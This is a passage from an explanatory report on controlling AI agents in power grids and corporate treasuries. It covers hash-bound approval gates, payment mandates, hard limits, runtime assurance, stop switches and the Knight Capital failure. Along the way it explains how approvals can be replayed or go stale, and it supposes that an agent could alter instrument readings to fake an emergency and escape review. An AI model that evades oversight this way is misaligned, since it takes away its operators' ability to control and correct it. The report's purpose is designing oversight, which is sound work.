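where $H$ is the hash function, and the reviewer's approval is a digital signature on $h$. Just before release, the gate computes $h$ again from the command it is about to send, and it stops if the result has changed. The gate has to write every action in a fixed format, because "2.4m" and "2,400,000" mean the same to a person but have different fingerprints.

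The hash protects only the values included in it. If a battery command gives a rate of 60 megawatts but no end time, the approval does not limit how long the battery can run at that rate.

The conditions need more care than the parameters. The flow on every line changes from second to second, so an exact snapshot of the grid would never match again. The approval should contain ranges, such as "parallel line below 80% of its limit", and the gate should test live measurements against them. Wang warns that two stored records can match each other when both are out of date. The grid agent's stale breaker record, for example, would match the agent's own files, but a check against the breaker's actual position would reveal the error. If the position sensor were also faulty, only a different measurement, such as the current through the breaker, would reveal it.

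Because nobody can list every condition that matters, an approval should expire after a fixed time even if all the listed conditions still hold.

The one-time number ensures that an approval works only once. Software often resends a payment when the bank doesn't answer, and without the number, one approval could pay the supplier twice. *Agenra* (2026) states as a formal theorem that each permit releases at most one command and is used up even if the command fails. If the bank's reply gets lost, the company has to find out whether the payment went through, and only then can anyone request a new approval. A company that runs gates in two data centres has to give them one shared list of used numbers. Otherwise, as Wang points out, each gate could accept a copy of the same approval.

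These checks are quick. Lan, Kaul and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Trust Runtime Verification for Agentic Payment Protocols*, simulated payment approvals and found that checking that an approval matched its context and had not already been used took about 3.8 milliseconds at 10,000 transactions per second. Wang timed 4,800 writes to cloud storage. When the approval already existed, 95% of the final checks finished within about 10 or 11 milliseconds, compared with 25 to 334 milliseconds when the gate had to request approval then. Preparing approvals early didn't make the whole job faster, though. In the test with one write at a time, the average total time rose from 0.05 to 4.3 seconds, most of it waiting. Software issued the approvals in both studies. A person needs at least seconds, so the final check adds almost nothing to the time a human review takes.

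### Older gates in substations and treasuries

Substation engineers have long used a two-step command called select-before-operate. It is supported by two communication standards, DNP3, which is common at North American utilities, and IEC 61850, an international standard for substations. The control centre sends a "select" message that names a device. The device's controller checks that the device is available, reserves it and returns a confirmation. The control centre then sends an "operate" message, and the controller acts only if this message arrives within a set time and matches the selection.

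In DNP3, the operate message must repeat the selected command exactly. IEC 61850 has several versions, and in the stricter ones the controller also reports whether the breaker reached the requested position.

Select-before-operate guards against operating the wrong device. It catches garbled messages, gives an operator who clicked on breaker 14 instead of breaker 41 a chance to notice, and keeps two control centres from operating the same device at once. It doesn't check whether opening breaker 41 is a good idea. A substation's interlocks can block some operations that are dangerous at the substation itself, such as opening a switch under load when it isn't built to interrupt current, but they don't normally account for a line 100 kilometres away that is about to overload.

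Neither standard requires a person to act between the two messages. Software can send both, and so could an AI agent with control access. Select-before-operate is useful after an approval gate as a last check on the target, but it can't replace the gate.

Treasuries have a different tradition, a form of dual control, which requires two people to take part before an action goes ahead. A clerk enters the supplier, account and amount, and the bank's portal holds the payment in a queue until a different user releases it. Some systems also make the second person retype the amount, which catches a wrong digit that a tired reader would miss.

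Dual control catches one person's mistakes and stops a dishonest employee from sending money alone. It fails if both people believe a forged invoice or if they collude.

If an AI treasury agent enters a payment and an officer releases it, the portal registers two users, but only one person has taken part. A manufacturer that used to have dual control would have lost it without changing any settings, and would need a second reviewer to restore it.

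### Three designs for AI agents

Current designs for agents draw on both traditions. A survey that Kodathala and colleagues cite found some form of approval during operation in 15 of 21 agent systems in production. The most common design uses deny, allow and ask rules. In Huang and Zhou's scheme, deny rules always take priority. Without that priority, a rule allowing all payments under €100,000 to established payees could let through a payment to a payee who has since come under sanctions. The scheme also depends on how finely the rules sort actions, because coarse rules stop too much harmless work and very fine ones are a burden to maintain. According to Huang and Zhou, Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code has five settings, ranging from asking before anything dangerous to never asking.

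An approval gate can offer alternatives to outright refusal. Under *OpenPort Protocol* (2026), if an agent requests an action it may not execute alone, the server saves the action as a draft and returns a fixed reason code. An administrator can also let the agent act without approval, but only for a limited time and with named tools. Podala Narasimha pairs each risky tool with a harmless version that only writes a plan, so much of the work can go through ordinary review.

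Deny, allow and ask rules determine which actions reach a person, and hash-bound approvals ensure that the action the person approved is the one that runs. In scripted trials by Kodathala and colleagues, a gate with this protection stopped every substituted or reused approval, while approvals without it always failed to stop them. They also found that confirming on a separate phone added no measurable protection over a trusted screen on the agent's own computer. This surprising result may not hold where an attacker controls the whole computer.

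Signed purchase mandates let other companies verify that a user approved a purchase. The best-known scheme is Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), for agents that shop on a person's behalf. According to AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, the merchant first signs the contents of the basket. The agent then prepares a Checkout Mandate for the merchant and a Payment Mandate for the companies that handle the money, both of which include a hash of the signed basket. The user sees what the mandates contain and signs them on a "trusted surface", a screen that no language model controls. Each company checks its mandate with deterministic code before it goes ahead, and returns a signed receipt.

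AP2 also has a mode for when the user is absent. The user signs limits in advance, such as a maximum price, and the agent later signs the exact purchase with its own key. The merchant and the payment companies check that the purchase falls within the limits. AP2 recommends that these advance mandates expire as soon as the task allows. The person approves the limits but not the purchase itself, so this mode would not satisfy a rule that a person must approve each new payee.

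A mandate also can't show that the user was well informed. *Beyond the Mandate* (Aviv, Gandh and colleagues, 2026) concludes that valid signatures alone do not establish that a purchase matches what the user wanted, because the information that shaped the purchase lies outside the signature. In the treasury example, the officer's signature on the €2.4 million payment would be valid whether or not the officer was well informed.

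Other schemes for agent payments are at an earlier stage. EMVCo, the body that manages the specifications for chip cards, took comments until 30 September 2026 on a draft framework that would give banks and merchants a shared record of what a customer has authorised. This record could help enforce a cumulative budget across many sellers. Ant International, Visa and Mastercard are working to make their agent protocols compatible, as McConvey (2026) reported in *Ant International, Visa, Mastercard work to make agentic protocols interoperable*.

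| Design | What the person approves | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Deny, allow and ask rules | Any action the rules don't settle | In wide use, but Huang and Zhou and Podala Narasimha describe it without measuring how well it works, and Raghav and colleagues only propose their policy engine |
| Hash-bound approval | One exact command | Wang timed it on cloud storage, and Kodathala and colleagues tested it with scripts and language models |
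| AP2 mandate, user present | One exact purchase | Lan and colleagues simulated an earlier version, and Aviv and colleagues examined v0.2 on their own testbed because they found no complete public deployment |
| AP2 mandate, user absent | Limits on later purchases | Aviv and colleagues covered this mode on the same testbed |

The tests checked whether the software enforces an approval correctly. They did not involve human reviewers or a power grid, so they don't show whether the approval was a good decision.

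### What a specification contains

*Trustworthy Orchestration Artificial Intelligence by the Ten Criteria with Control-Plane Governance* (Kang, Yang and Amin, 2025) requires that authorised operators be able to supervise, validate or override all critical decisions. The "or" makes this requirement very loose, because a control room where someone occasionally glances at a dashboard could claim to comply, as could one with a strict approval gate. A gate's specification has to be exact enough for an engineer to program the gate from it and for an auditor to check afterwards that the gate followed it.

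The specification of an approval gate starts with the action class and its parameters, meaning the kind of command and every value that can vary, with units. The gate should refuse a proposal that leaves a value out. The specification then defines the trigger, which determines when the action needs approval. The trigger should be a condition the gate can measure itself, such as "the account number changed in the last 30 days", rather than one that depends on the agent, such as "the agent is unsure".

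The specification should state the role and qualifications of eligible reviewers, the people whose approval counts, and exclude others, such as whoever asked the agent for the action. The evidence field lists what reviewers must see and where it must come from. A reviewer who sees only the agent's summary can check little except whether it is coherent, so the important facts should come from sources other than the agent. If a supplier's account has changed, the evidence should include the result of a phone call to a number the company had on file before the change.

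The deadline is the latest moment at which the reviewer can usefully answer. It has to leave time for whatever happens next:

$$T_{\text{deadline}} \le T_{\text{harm}} - \max(t_{\text{execute}},\ t_{\text{fallback}})$$

Here $T_{\text{harm}}$ is the time to harm, and $t_{\text{execute}}$ and $t_{\text{fallback}}$ are the times that the action and the fallback need to take effect. If serious damage becomes unavoidable after 20 minutes, and the switching takes one minute and the fallback takes five, then the reviewer has at most 15 minutes to decide.

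The fallback state is what the system does if the reviewer refuses, nobody answers in time, or someone switches the agent off. If the specification says only "do nothing", a battery that is discharging at 60 megawatts when its agent stops sending commands may continue until it is empty. The specification should instead give a set-point, such as a gradual return to zero over ten minutes.

Scope and expiry state how many times the gate can use an approval, for how long and under what conditions. The expiry is separate from the deadline, which limits how long the reviewer has to answer.

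The escalation rule specifies whom to ask next and when. Escalation has to happen well before the deadline and must not reset it, because the overheating line keeps getting hotter while the supervisor reads the request. The log should hold the proposal, the evidence as the reviewer saw it, the answer, the measurements at release and the result. It should include proposals that people rejected or never answered, since an auditor who sees only approvals can't tell whether anyone ever refuses.

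### Two specifications written out

The following specifications cover planned work on a transmission line and a payment to a new payee. All times and limits are invented, and a real operator or treasury would set its own.

| Field | Opening a transmission line for planned work | Payment to a new payee |
|---|---|---|
| Action class | Open the breakers at both ends of one line | Make one bank transfer to an account the company has never paid |
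| Parameters | Line, breakers, order of opening, start time, planned return to service | Legal name, account number, amount, currency, invoice number, payment date |
| Trigger | Every proposal to open a line | Every first payment to an account, including an established supplier's new account |
| Eligible reviewers | The qualified transmission operator on shift, plus a second operator who checks the switching steps; neither may have requested the work | Two treasury officers, one to confirm the account and one to release the money; neither may have added the payee |
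| Evidence | Breaker positions and line flows from SCADA, at most 10 seconds old; a power-flow study, run outside the agent, of what happens if another line then fails; the crew's work permit; the agent's reasons, labelled as such | Invoice and purchase order; the account holder's name according to the bank; a note of a call to a phone number the company found independently of the payment request; the agent's reasons, labelled as such |
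| Deadline | 30 minutes before the planned start | 3 p.m. on the payment date, one hour before the bank's cut-off |
| Fallback state | The line stays in service, the crew does not start, and the work goes back to the planners | The money stays in the company's account, and the payment waits for up to five business days before the gate cancels it |
| Scope and expiry | One opening, within 15 minutes of the planned start; void if a breaker is not in the expected position, another line has tripped, or a nearby line is above 80% of its limit | One transfer of the exact amount, before that day's cut-off; void if the invoice, the account or the supplier's record changes |
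| Escalation | To the shift supervisor one hour before the deadline | To the head of treasury two hours before the deadline, and never to whoever requested the payment |
| Log | Proposal, evidence shown, reviewers, times, measurements at release, final breaker positions | Proposal, evidence shown, reviewers, times, account details at release, the bank's confirmation |

The approval covers only opening the line. Closing it while the crew is still at work could kill someone, so closing it needs a separate approval with its own evidence, starting with confirmation that everyone is clear.

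The payment needs two officers because the agent has taken over the clerk's job. The officers have different tasks because, if both looked at the same invoice on the same screen, the second would add little protection against a convincing forgery. The phone call is the check most likely to stop the fraud in the treasury example, provided the officer doesn't take the number from the forged email.

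The specification for the line suits only planned work. In an emergency, its half-hour deadline and its fallback of keeping the line in service could both be dangerous.

### When nobody answers in time

If the reviewer misses the deadline, a gate can reject the action, hold it for longer, or let it proceed without approval. Rejecting the action is safe only if leaving things as they are is safe, though rejection is often regarded as the safe choice.

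Let $p$ be the chance that the proposal is wrong, $L$ the loss from carrying out a wrong proposal, and $B$ the loss from failing to carry out a right one. Proceeding has the lower expected loss when $pL < (1-p)B$, which means when

$$p < \frac{B}{B+L}$$

The table applies this to four invented cases. The margin call is a broker's demand for extra collateral. If the money doesn't arrive in time, the broker may sell the company's positions at a loss.

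| Action awaiting approval | Loss from not acting, $B$ | Loss from acting wrongly, $L$ | Proceeding is better if $p$ is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening a line for planned work | $20,000 | $50 million | 0.04% |
| Opening a line to stop a cascading outage | $50 million | $50 million | 50% |
| Paying a new payee | €5,000 | €2.4 million | 0.2% |
| Paying a margin call | €1.6 million | €2.4 million | 40% |

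The loss from a blackout can only be estimated roughly, but the values in the last column are so far apart that rough estimates are enough. An operator would need to be extremely confident in the agent to let it open a line for routine work without review. In the emergency, letting the agent proceed is better even if it is wrong a third of the time.

Holding the request suits the new payee best. A weekend's delay costs a little interest and perhaps a late fee, and the officers can review the same invoice and evidence on Monday. Holding works badly for switching, because a plan based on Friday's power flows may be misleading within minutes and is useless by Monday. A switching proposal should lapse and the agent should prepare a new one from current data. During a cascading outage, holding amounts to rejecting, because the damage occurs while the request waits.

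Each action class therefore needs its own default, and some need one for normal conditions and another for emergencies. If both companies always rejected unanswered requests, a missed call in the control room could let an outage spread. If both always proceeded, a fraudster would only have to wait until the treasury office was empty. Setting one default per sector wouldn't work either, as the margin call and the planned line work show.

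Proceeding without an answer, which is level 6 on the 1978 scale, is easier to defend if people have approved the action in advance. For example, the operators could agree that the gate may open one particular line if its flow stays above 120% of its limit for five minutes and nobody has answered. They would have time to study the consequences and disagree before any emergency. The flow reading would have to come from instruments that the agent can't alter, because otherwise the agent could fake an emergency to avoid review.

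Such an advance approval resembles AP2's mode for absent users, and it becomes outdated in the same way. If opening a line relieved an overload last summer, the same action might cause one after a new wind farm connects nearby. The operators should therefore give the approval an expiry date and repeat the study whenever the grid around the line changes.

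## Automatic limits and stop switches

Approving the opening of an overloaded line in advance is close to an automatic control, because nobody makes a decision when the line overloads. If this works for one line, perhaps grid operators and banks could write enough such rules that nobody would need to approve individual actions.

A hard limit blocks an action automatically instead of sending it to a person for approval, and neither the AI system nor its reviewer can override the limit during operation. A stop switch ends activity already under way by halting the system or withdrawing its authority to act. A person or a program can trigger the switch.

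Suppose the grid agent tries to discharge its 100-megawatt battery at 120 megawatts. A hard limit in the battery's own controller blocks the command, and the operator doesn't need to review it because the equipment can't discharge that fast. A command for 60 megawatts is within the limit, so it goes to the gate. If the operator approves it and a nearby line then starts to overheat, the operator needs a stop switch, because the discharge has already passed the other two controls.

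### Limits built into the grid

Protection relays are the most familiar hard limits on a grid. An overcurrent relay, for instance, opens a circuit breaker when the current stays too high for too long, and the larger the current, the shorter the wait. On one widely used international curve, the wait in seconds is

$$t = M \cdot \frac{0.14}{(I/I_s)^{0.02} - 1}$$

where $I$ is the measured current, $I_s$ the current above which the relay starts timing, and $M$ a multiplier that engineers choose so that the relay nearest a fault acts first. With $M$ at 0.1, the relay waits about one second at twice $I_s$ and 0.3 seconds at ten times $I_s$. A reviewer would barely have started reading by then.

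Interlocks are hard limits too. Before crews work on a line, an earthing switch connects it to the ground, and an interlock keeps that switch from closing while the line is live.

Power stations also have safety instrumented systems, which use their own sensors, logic and valves to bring a process to a safe state when a measurement crosses a limit. If the flame in a gas-fired boiler goes out, such a system shuts the fuel valves before unburnt gas can build up and explode. Many of these systems use three sensors and act when two agree, so one faulty sensor can't shut the plant down or prevent a necessary shutdown. If each sensor has a 1% chance of failing to respond, and the failures are independent, the chance that at least two fail together is about 0.03%.

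That reliability depends on keeping the safety system simple and separate from the equipment that normally runs the plant. Sharma and Pursiainen cite a 2024 technical report from the standards body ISO that covers using non-AI safety functions to keep AI-controlled equipment safe. CISA and ASD's ACSC, the American and Australian cybersecurity agencies, write in joint guidance with agencies from several other countries that large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology.

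### A simple controller behind a complex one

Relays and safety instrumented systems protect equipment by disconnecting it or shutting it down, even when the grid needs it. Runtime assurance is a gentler limit that keeps the equipment running but changes what controls it. Its best-known form is the Simplex architecture, which the computer scientist Lui Sha developed. According to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), Simplex was originally meant for testing complex new controllers on safety-critical systems and for updating control software while a system was running.

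Simplex has three parts: a complex controller that performs well but isn't guaranteed to be safe, a simple controller that performs less well but can handle dangerous situations, and a monitor that switches between them. Engineers first work out the set of states from which the simple controller can still keep the system safe. The monitor keeps the complex controller running only as long as its next action can't take the system out of that set.

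On a transmission line, the switch has to happen before the flow reaches the limit:

$$F_{\text{switch}} = F_{\text{max}} - r\,(\Delta t + t_s)$$

$F_{\text{max}}$ is the limit, $r$ is the fastest the flow could rise, $\Delta t$ is the time between checks, and $t_s$ is the time the simple controller needs to stop the rise. Suppose the limit is 400 megawatts, the flow can rise by 1 megawatt per second, and both times are 10 seconds. The simple controller must take over at 380 megawatts. If the engineers can only prove that the flow never rises faster than 3 megawatts per second, it must take over at 340 megawatts, and the agent can't use the last 60 megawatts below the limit.

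Much current research tries to reduce that waste. Jäger, Friedrich and Seyffer (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, use several simple controllers and choose among them as conditions change, which gives the complex controller more room to operate. Their design kept mobile robots safe during deliberately introduced faults. They also note that safety filters, an alternative that corrects individual commands, can make the output fluctuate rapidly. Simplex also needs a rule for when to return control to the complex controller. In *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025), this happens once the system is safe and stable. For the transmission line, that might mean waiting until the flow is below 360 megawatts, since a return at 379 could set off another takeover within seconds.

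An automatic checking mechanism would appeal to a grid operator because the safety case would not depend on the AI model. According to the draft paper *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (2026), if the safety argument rests only on the checking mechanism, a company could retrain or replace the model without repeating the argument. That would be valuable with language models, which vendors replace every few months. But the paper also warns that a widely used way of certifying these systems violates the conditions required for this benefit. Under the approach in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026), the learned controller likewise keeps its authority only while the assumptions behind the safety case hold, so somebody has to state those assumptions and the monitor has to be able to check them.

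Malik (2026), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation*, applied a safety layer to a learned grid controller. The controller had learned by trial and error in Grid2Op, a grid simulator, to reroute power and adjust generation. Before each action, a "shield" simulated the result and rejected the action if it would load any line above 100% of its limit. The shield then substituted a safer action. Malik ran the controllers on a small test grid with 14 nodes for up to 200 steps, and a run ended early if the grid collapsed. These are the averages over 30 runs without added disturbances:

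| Controller | Steps survived, out of 200 | Highest line loading |
|---|---|---|
| Learned, without shield | 164.3 | 92% |
| Learned, with shield | 187.6 | 89% |
| Apparently random actions, with shield | 102.1 | 96% |

In a harder test, Malik forced a line out of service. The unshielded controller lasted fewer than 50 steps on average. A two-level version, in which one part set goals and a shielded part carried them out, lasted all 200 steps and rarely needed correction. Malik also reports that the two-level version worked on a larger grid without retraining, but says in one place that this grid has 59 lines and in another that it has 118 nodes. These figures seem inconsistent, because a connected network of 118 nodes needs at least 117 lines.

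Random actions behind the shield did much worse than a decent controller without one, so the table doesn't support Malik's claim that the shield enforces safety whatever the quality of the controller. A likely reason is that the shield looks only a short way ahead, so a series of acceptable steps can lead to a position with no good next step. Even with a shield, the good controller averaged fewer than 200 steps, so some of its runs must have ended in failure. The shield's forecasts also seem to have come from the same simulator that stood in for the grid, whereas a real operator's model will be wrong in places. On this evidence, shields seem worth having, but a good controller is still necessary.

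### Limits in trading

A simple controller can move a battery back from its limit, but it cannot recover money from someone else's account or undo a trade. Financial firms therefore apply their hard limits just before sending an order.

In the United States, these limits are legally required under Rule 15c3-5, the Market Access Rule, which the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted in November 2010. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) summarises the rule's requirements for brokers with direct access to an exchange. Their controls must prevent orders that would exceed preset credit or capital thresholds for each customer and for the firm as a whole. They must also stop orders with an implausible price or size and orders that look like duplicates. The broker's chief executive must certify every year that the controls comply.

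The EU's version is more specific. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), usually called RTS 6, requires algorithmic trading firms to have five controls. The errors in the last column are illustrative.

| Control | What it does | An error it could catch |
|---|---|---|
| Price collar | Blocks orders outside a set price range | A price of €5 instead of €50 |
| Maximum value | Blocks orders worth an unusual amount | An amount in the wrong currency |
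| Maximum volume | Blocks orders of an unusual size | A quantity with two extra zeros |
| Message limit | Caps the number of orders, changes and cancellations | A program that places and cancels the same order in a loop |
| Execution throttle | Disables the system after a set number of repeated executions | A strategy that never registers that it has finished |

After the throttle acts, a designated member of staff must re-enable the system. A firm can also release an order that its controls have blocked, but only for a specific trade in exceptional circumstances. The limit then works as an approval gate, because the risk function must verify the order and a designated person must authorise it.

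Traders have an interest in softer limits. The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) reviewed firms' controls in 2024, following a flash crash in Nordic shares that began with a trading error at Citigroup in 2022. Most firms had the controls, but their practices differed and were not always robust. In response, ESMA's non-binding *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026) separates hard blocks from soft ones. A trader may dismiss a soft block, preferably after retyping the order's details. ESMA doesn't count a block as hard if traders can dismiss it on their own or get around it by splitting the order into smaller pieces.

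ESMA also recommends coding hard blocks into the trading algorithm itself where possible. That makes sense for a fixed program but is poor advice for an AI agent that can write or change code. Such an agent's limits should be set on a separate machine that it can't access.

RTS 6 also requires a stop switch, called "kill functionality". A firm must be able to immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders on every trading venue, and it must know which algorithm, trader or client is behind each order. ESMA's *Kill functionality* (2017) explains that a firm may use a combination of switches and procedures instead of a single literal button, provided that one decision can withdraw all its orders at once. Cancelling orders does not reverse completed trades, so a firm that stops a runaway program still owns whatever the program bought.

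### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

Knight Capital was an American broker that handled about 10% of trading volume in listed US shares. Its order router, SMARS, split customers' "parent" orders into smaller "child" orders for the exchanges. Knight had written new router code for a retail investor programme that the New York Stock Exchange was due to start on 1 August 2012.

The new code replaced an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003 but never removed. To save effort, the programmers reused the flag that had activated Power Peg. They also overlooked a 2005 change that moved the counter used to stop Power Peg once it had filled a parent order. Nobody had tested Power Peg since that change.

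Knight began installing the new code on 27 July, a few servers at a time, and a technician missed one of the eight. Knight had no written procedure requiring a second technician to check, and no one did. Starting at about 8:01 on the morning of 1 August, an internal system sent staff 97 emails before the market opened at 9:30. The emails named the router and gave the error "Power Peg disabled", but Knight had not designed them as alerts, and staff did not generally read them.

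Seven servers handled the new orders correctly. On the eighth, the reused flag activated Power Peg. Another part of Knight's system had recorded that the parent orders were complete, but the router never received that information, so Power Peg kept sending child orders. In about 45 minutes, SMARS produced over 4 million trades in 154 stocks from 212 small customer orders, for a total of more than 397 million shares. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 stocks and short positions of about $3.15 billion in 74 others. It lost more than $460 million.

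Staff were watching for much of this time, and senior staff saw a large position building up at the opening in a holding account with a $2 million limit. Their monitoring screen didn't display the limit, raised no automatic alarm, lagged when trading was heavy, and wasn't linked to the router, so it couldn't stop the orders. While orders kept flowing, technicians tried to fix the fault by removing the new code from the seven healthy servers, which activated Power Peg on those servers too.

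A hard limit at the router's exit would have stopped the orders. For a parent order of $Q$ shares, the rule could have been as simple as

$$\text{shares traded} + \text{shares in open child orders} \le Q$$

Knight had controls further upstream, but the SEC found no adequate control at the router to compare outgoing orders with incoming ones. Connecting the $2 million account limit to the router would also have worked. Knight took on an average of about $2.5 million of new positions every second that morning, so at that rate the account would have passed its limit in under a second.

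Human approval of individual orders would have been useless, because the 212 customer orders were legitimate and nobody could have read the millions that followed. The SEC concluded that a simple double-check of the code installation the week before could have revealed the server it had missed and prevented the failure. Installing code was infrequent and slow enough for a person to check, and it determined what the router would do millions of times.

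Knight agreed to pay $12 million, without admitting or denying the findings, to settle the first enforcement action under the Market Access Rule (SEC, 2013).

### Could limits replace approval?

The Knight case is good evidence for the argument that limits should replace approvals. A hard limit takes effect in milliseconds and works the same way at any hour, however long it has been running. Engineers can test it against thousands of cases before they depend on it. An approval gate needs an attentive person present and delays every harmless action it holds. If a company can describe an unacceptable action precisely enough to block it, asking someone about it adds delay and a chance of error.

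That argument works only if the company can express the harm as a measurable limit. It can do so for an overheating line, because instruments measure current and temperature, but not for the treasury agent's €2.4 million payment. The amount is normal for this supplier, the invoice matches a purchase order, and no field in the payment instruction shows that the email about the new account came from a fraudster. A hard limit could refuse every payment to a changed account, but it would also block payments to suppliers that really have changed banks.

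A more sophisticated check might also judge whether the email is honest. But it would probably be another learned model, so it would lack the simplicity that makes a hard limit trustworthy.

The limit must also be right on the worst day, but engineers usually set it using data from ordinary days. Knight's price limit of 9.5% around the market price didn't apply to orders received before the opening, including the 212 that caused the trouble, and it wouldn't have stopped bad orders while prices moved by less than 9.5%. During the August 2003 blackout in the north-eastern United States and Ontario, relays operating as set spread the outage by disconnecting heavily loaded lines that had no fault, because low voltage combined with high current resembles a distant short circuit in a relay's measurements.

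A limit can also be too strict and block an action that would have helped. If the grid agent's battery has a hard limit of 10 megawatts per change, it can't deliver 60 megawatts to relieve a line about to fail. RTS 6 requires firms to adjust their risk limits as prices and liquidity change, so someone has to decide on new limits. ESMA expects risk and compliance staff to take part in any revision of hard blocks. Replacing approvals with limits therefore shifts some of the human approval from individual actions to the limits themselves. People have more time to decide on a limit than on an action, but they know less about the particular case.

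Limits must also stop individually permitted actions from combining to cause harm. Each of Knight's child orders was ordinary, but the total caused the damage. A limit on the total can prevent this, but only if it includes everything that matters. The position limits for some of Knight's trading groups, for example, did not count open orders. RTS 6 now requires firms to count every order as soon as they send it. The problem with the random controller in Malik's test is harder to fix, because no simple sum shows that a series of individually acceptable switching actions is using up the remaining safe moves. ESMA similarly warns that small recalibrations of a trading model can add up to a substantially different model that nobody has tested.

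Automatic limits can replace human approval for actions whose harm can be measured reliably and adds up in a known way. These include most of what relays, matching engines and order routers do, as well as small battery changes within a cumulative cap. New payees still need human approval, as does switching whose consequences depend on the rest of the grid.

Even where approval remains necessary, a hard limit reduces the damage when it fails. Suppose the manufacturer's bank refuses to send more than €3 million a day, whoever approves it. If a fraudster deceives both treasury officers, the company can lose €3 million before the next morning, a serious loss but one it can survive. The cap works without anyone having to judge whether an invoice is genuine. It should be well above the company's usual daily payments, or the officers will soon be asking the bank for exceptions.

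### Switching off safely

Limits and approvals apply before an agent acts, so a company also needs a way to stop an agent that is already doing damage. Switching off a grid controller is riskier than switching off a program that summarises documents, because the grid may be relying on what the controller is doing at that moment.

Suppose a small, isolated grid's frequency falls by 1 hertz for every 500 megawatts of supply it suddenly loses. If someone switches off the grid agent and its battery's output drops from 100 megawatts to zero, frequency falls from 60 to about 59.8 hertz, which the other generators can probably handle. If five such batteries run on the same software and the vendor stops them all at once because of a suspected fault, frequency falls to about 59 hertz. North American grids typically start disconnecting customers automatically before frequency gets that low, so using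 the stop switch would cause an outage.

Stopping an automated system halfway through a task can also cause harm. If a switching plan opens one breaker and then closes another, stopping between the two steps may leave the grid in an arrangement that nobody has studied. Stopping a trading program after it has bought shares but before it has sold the futures that hedge them leaves the firm exposed to a fall in price. The European Commission therefore requires trading systems to be able to shut down without creating disorderly trading, and requires firms to have other arrangements for managing the orders and positions left behind.

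| What the agent is doing | What a plain "off" may leave | A usable fallback state |
|---|---|---|
| Discharging a battery to relieve a line | A sudden loss of power, or a discharge that continues until the battery is empty | The battery's own controller lowers the output gradually while other power stations raise theirs |
| Carrying out a switching plan | One breaker moved and the other not | The operator completes or reverses the plan, using a study made before the first breaker moved |
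| Buying shares and hedging them | Shares without the hedge | The firm cancels open orders, and a named trader reduces the position |
| Preparing supplier payments | Payments that are already in the bank's queue and will still go out | The bank holds the queue, and officers release urgent payments themselves |

Withdrawing the agent's credentials stops new commands, but it doesn't cancel those that another system has already accepted, such as the payments in the last row.

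A fallback state also has to last until something better can take over. Suppose a battery is discharging at 60 megawatts with 30 megawatt-hours left, and the nearest spare power station needs 45 minutes to replace it. If the battery held that output, it would be empty after 30 minutes. Lowering the output steadily to zero over the 45 minutes would use only 22.5 megawatt-hours. That works if the power station can raise its output at the same pace, but not if it delivers nothing until the 45 minutes are up. An engineer can work this out in advance for different levels of charge, so that nobody has to do it during an emergency.

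A fallback must not depend on the part that failed. If a faulty sensor makes the agent misbehave, a simple controller reading the same sensor will be wrong too. If the network is down, a stop command sent over it won't arrive. The battery's local controller should therefore take its own measurements and start the fallback automatically if it loses contact with the control room.

CISA and ASD's ACSC advise operators to arrange for AI-enabled processes to revert to traditional automation or manual control, and to set the performance and safety thresholds that trigger this. They also warn that people who rely on AI may lose the manual skills they would then need. Manual control is a usable fallback only if the person taking over has practised it recently and can find out what the agent was doing, preferably from a source other than the agent.

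Operators can only be confident that a fallback works if they have tested it. RTS 6 requires trading firms to test their continuity arrangements every year. A grid operator could similarly switch off its agent on a mild spring afternoon, with staff ready and plenty of spare generation. When Knight's technicians removed the new code from the seven healthy servers, they in effect fell back to the previous version of the router. They had no reason to think it was dangerous, because nobody had tried the broken part in seven years.

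## How much time a reviewer has

A fallback state takes over when nobody answers in time. How often that happens depends on how quickly people can answer and how quickly the harm arrives. When a grid or a company urgently needs a response, human approval can help only if

$$t_{\text{notice}} + t_{\text{queue}} + t_{\text{understand}} + t_{\text{decide}} + t_{\text{execute}} < T_{\text{harm}}$$

The left side adds the time until the reviewer notices the request, the time it waits behind other requests, the time the reviewer needs to understand it and decide, and the time the approved action needs to take effect. If the fallback takes longer than the action, the last term must cover the fallback instead. $T_{\text{harm}}$ is the time to harm, as before.

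It is easy to underestimate how long a reviewer needs to respond to a request. A demonstration in which an attentive operator handles a single request measures only the time needed to understand it and decide. On a real shift, the operator may be on the phone when the request arrives, and six other requests may already be waiting.

The condition matters much less for actions that can wait, such as planned work on a transmission line.

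### From milliseconds to hours

The table compares common processes. The grid figures are based on NERC's standards and its reference document on balancing, the usual time to clear a fault on a high-voltage line, and the dispatch cycle at PJM and ERCOT. The trading figure is the average rate of Knight Capital's faulty router in 2012. The payment figures come from the EU's 2024 regulation on instant payments and the timetable of T2, the euro area's system for large payments.

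| Process | Time | Where human approval fits |
|---|---|---|
| A relay and breaker disconnect a faulty line | About 0.1 seconds | Only in choosing the relay's settings |
| Governors respond to a change in frequency | 10 to 60 seconds | Only in choosing the settings |
| Automatic generation control | New measurements at least every 6 seconds, corrections over 1 to 10 minutes | In choosing the settings; an operator can also suspend it |
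| Dispatch | New instructions every 5 minutes | For a few unusual instructions |
| Bringing the grid back within a critical limit | At most 30 minutes | For each action, if the reviewer hears of it quickly |
| Electronic trading | About 1,500 trades per second | In choosing limits and installing code |
| Instant payment in euros | At most 10 seconds | Before the payer sends it |
| Large-value payment | Seconds once sent, but the payer can wait until the cut-off, 5 p.m. in T2 | Before the payer sends it |

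Even an alert can come too late in trading. The EU's RTS 6 allows a trading firm's monitoring system five seconds to raise one. A firm trading as fast as Knight's router did would make more than 7,000 trades in that time.

For payments, the time available depends on who reviews them. A company's treasury officer may have all afternoon to check a €2.4 million payment before it leaves the company. If the company sends it as an instant payment, the bank has ten seconds for all its checks, so a bank employee can't usefully examine it.

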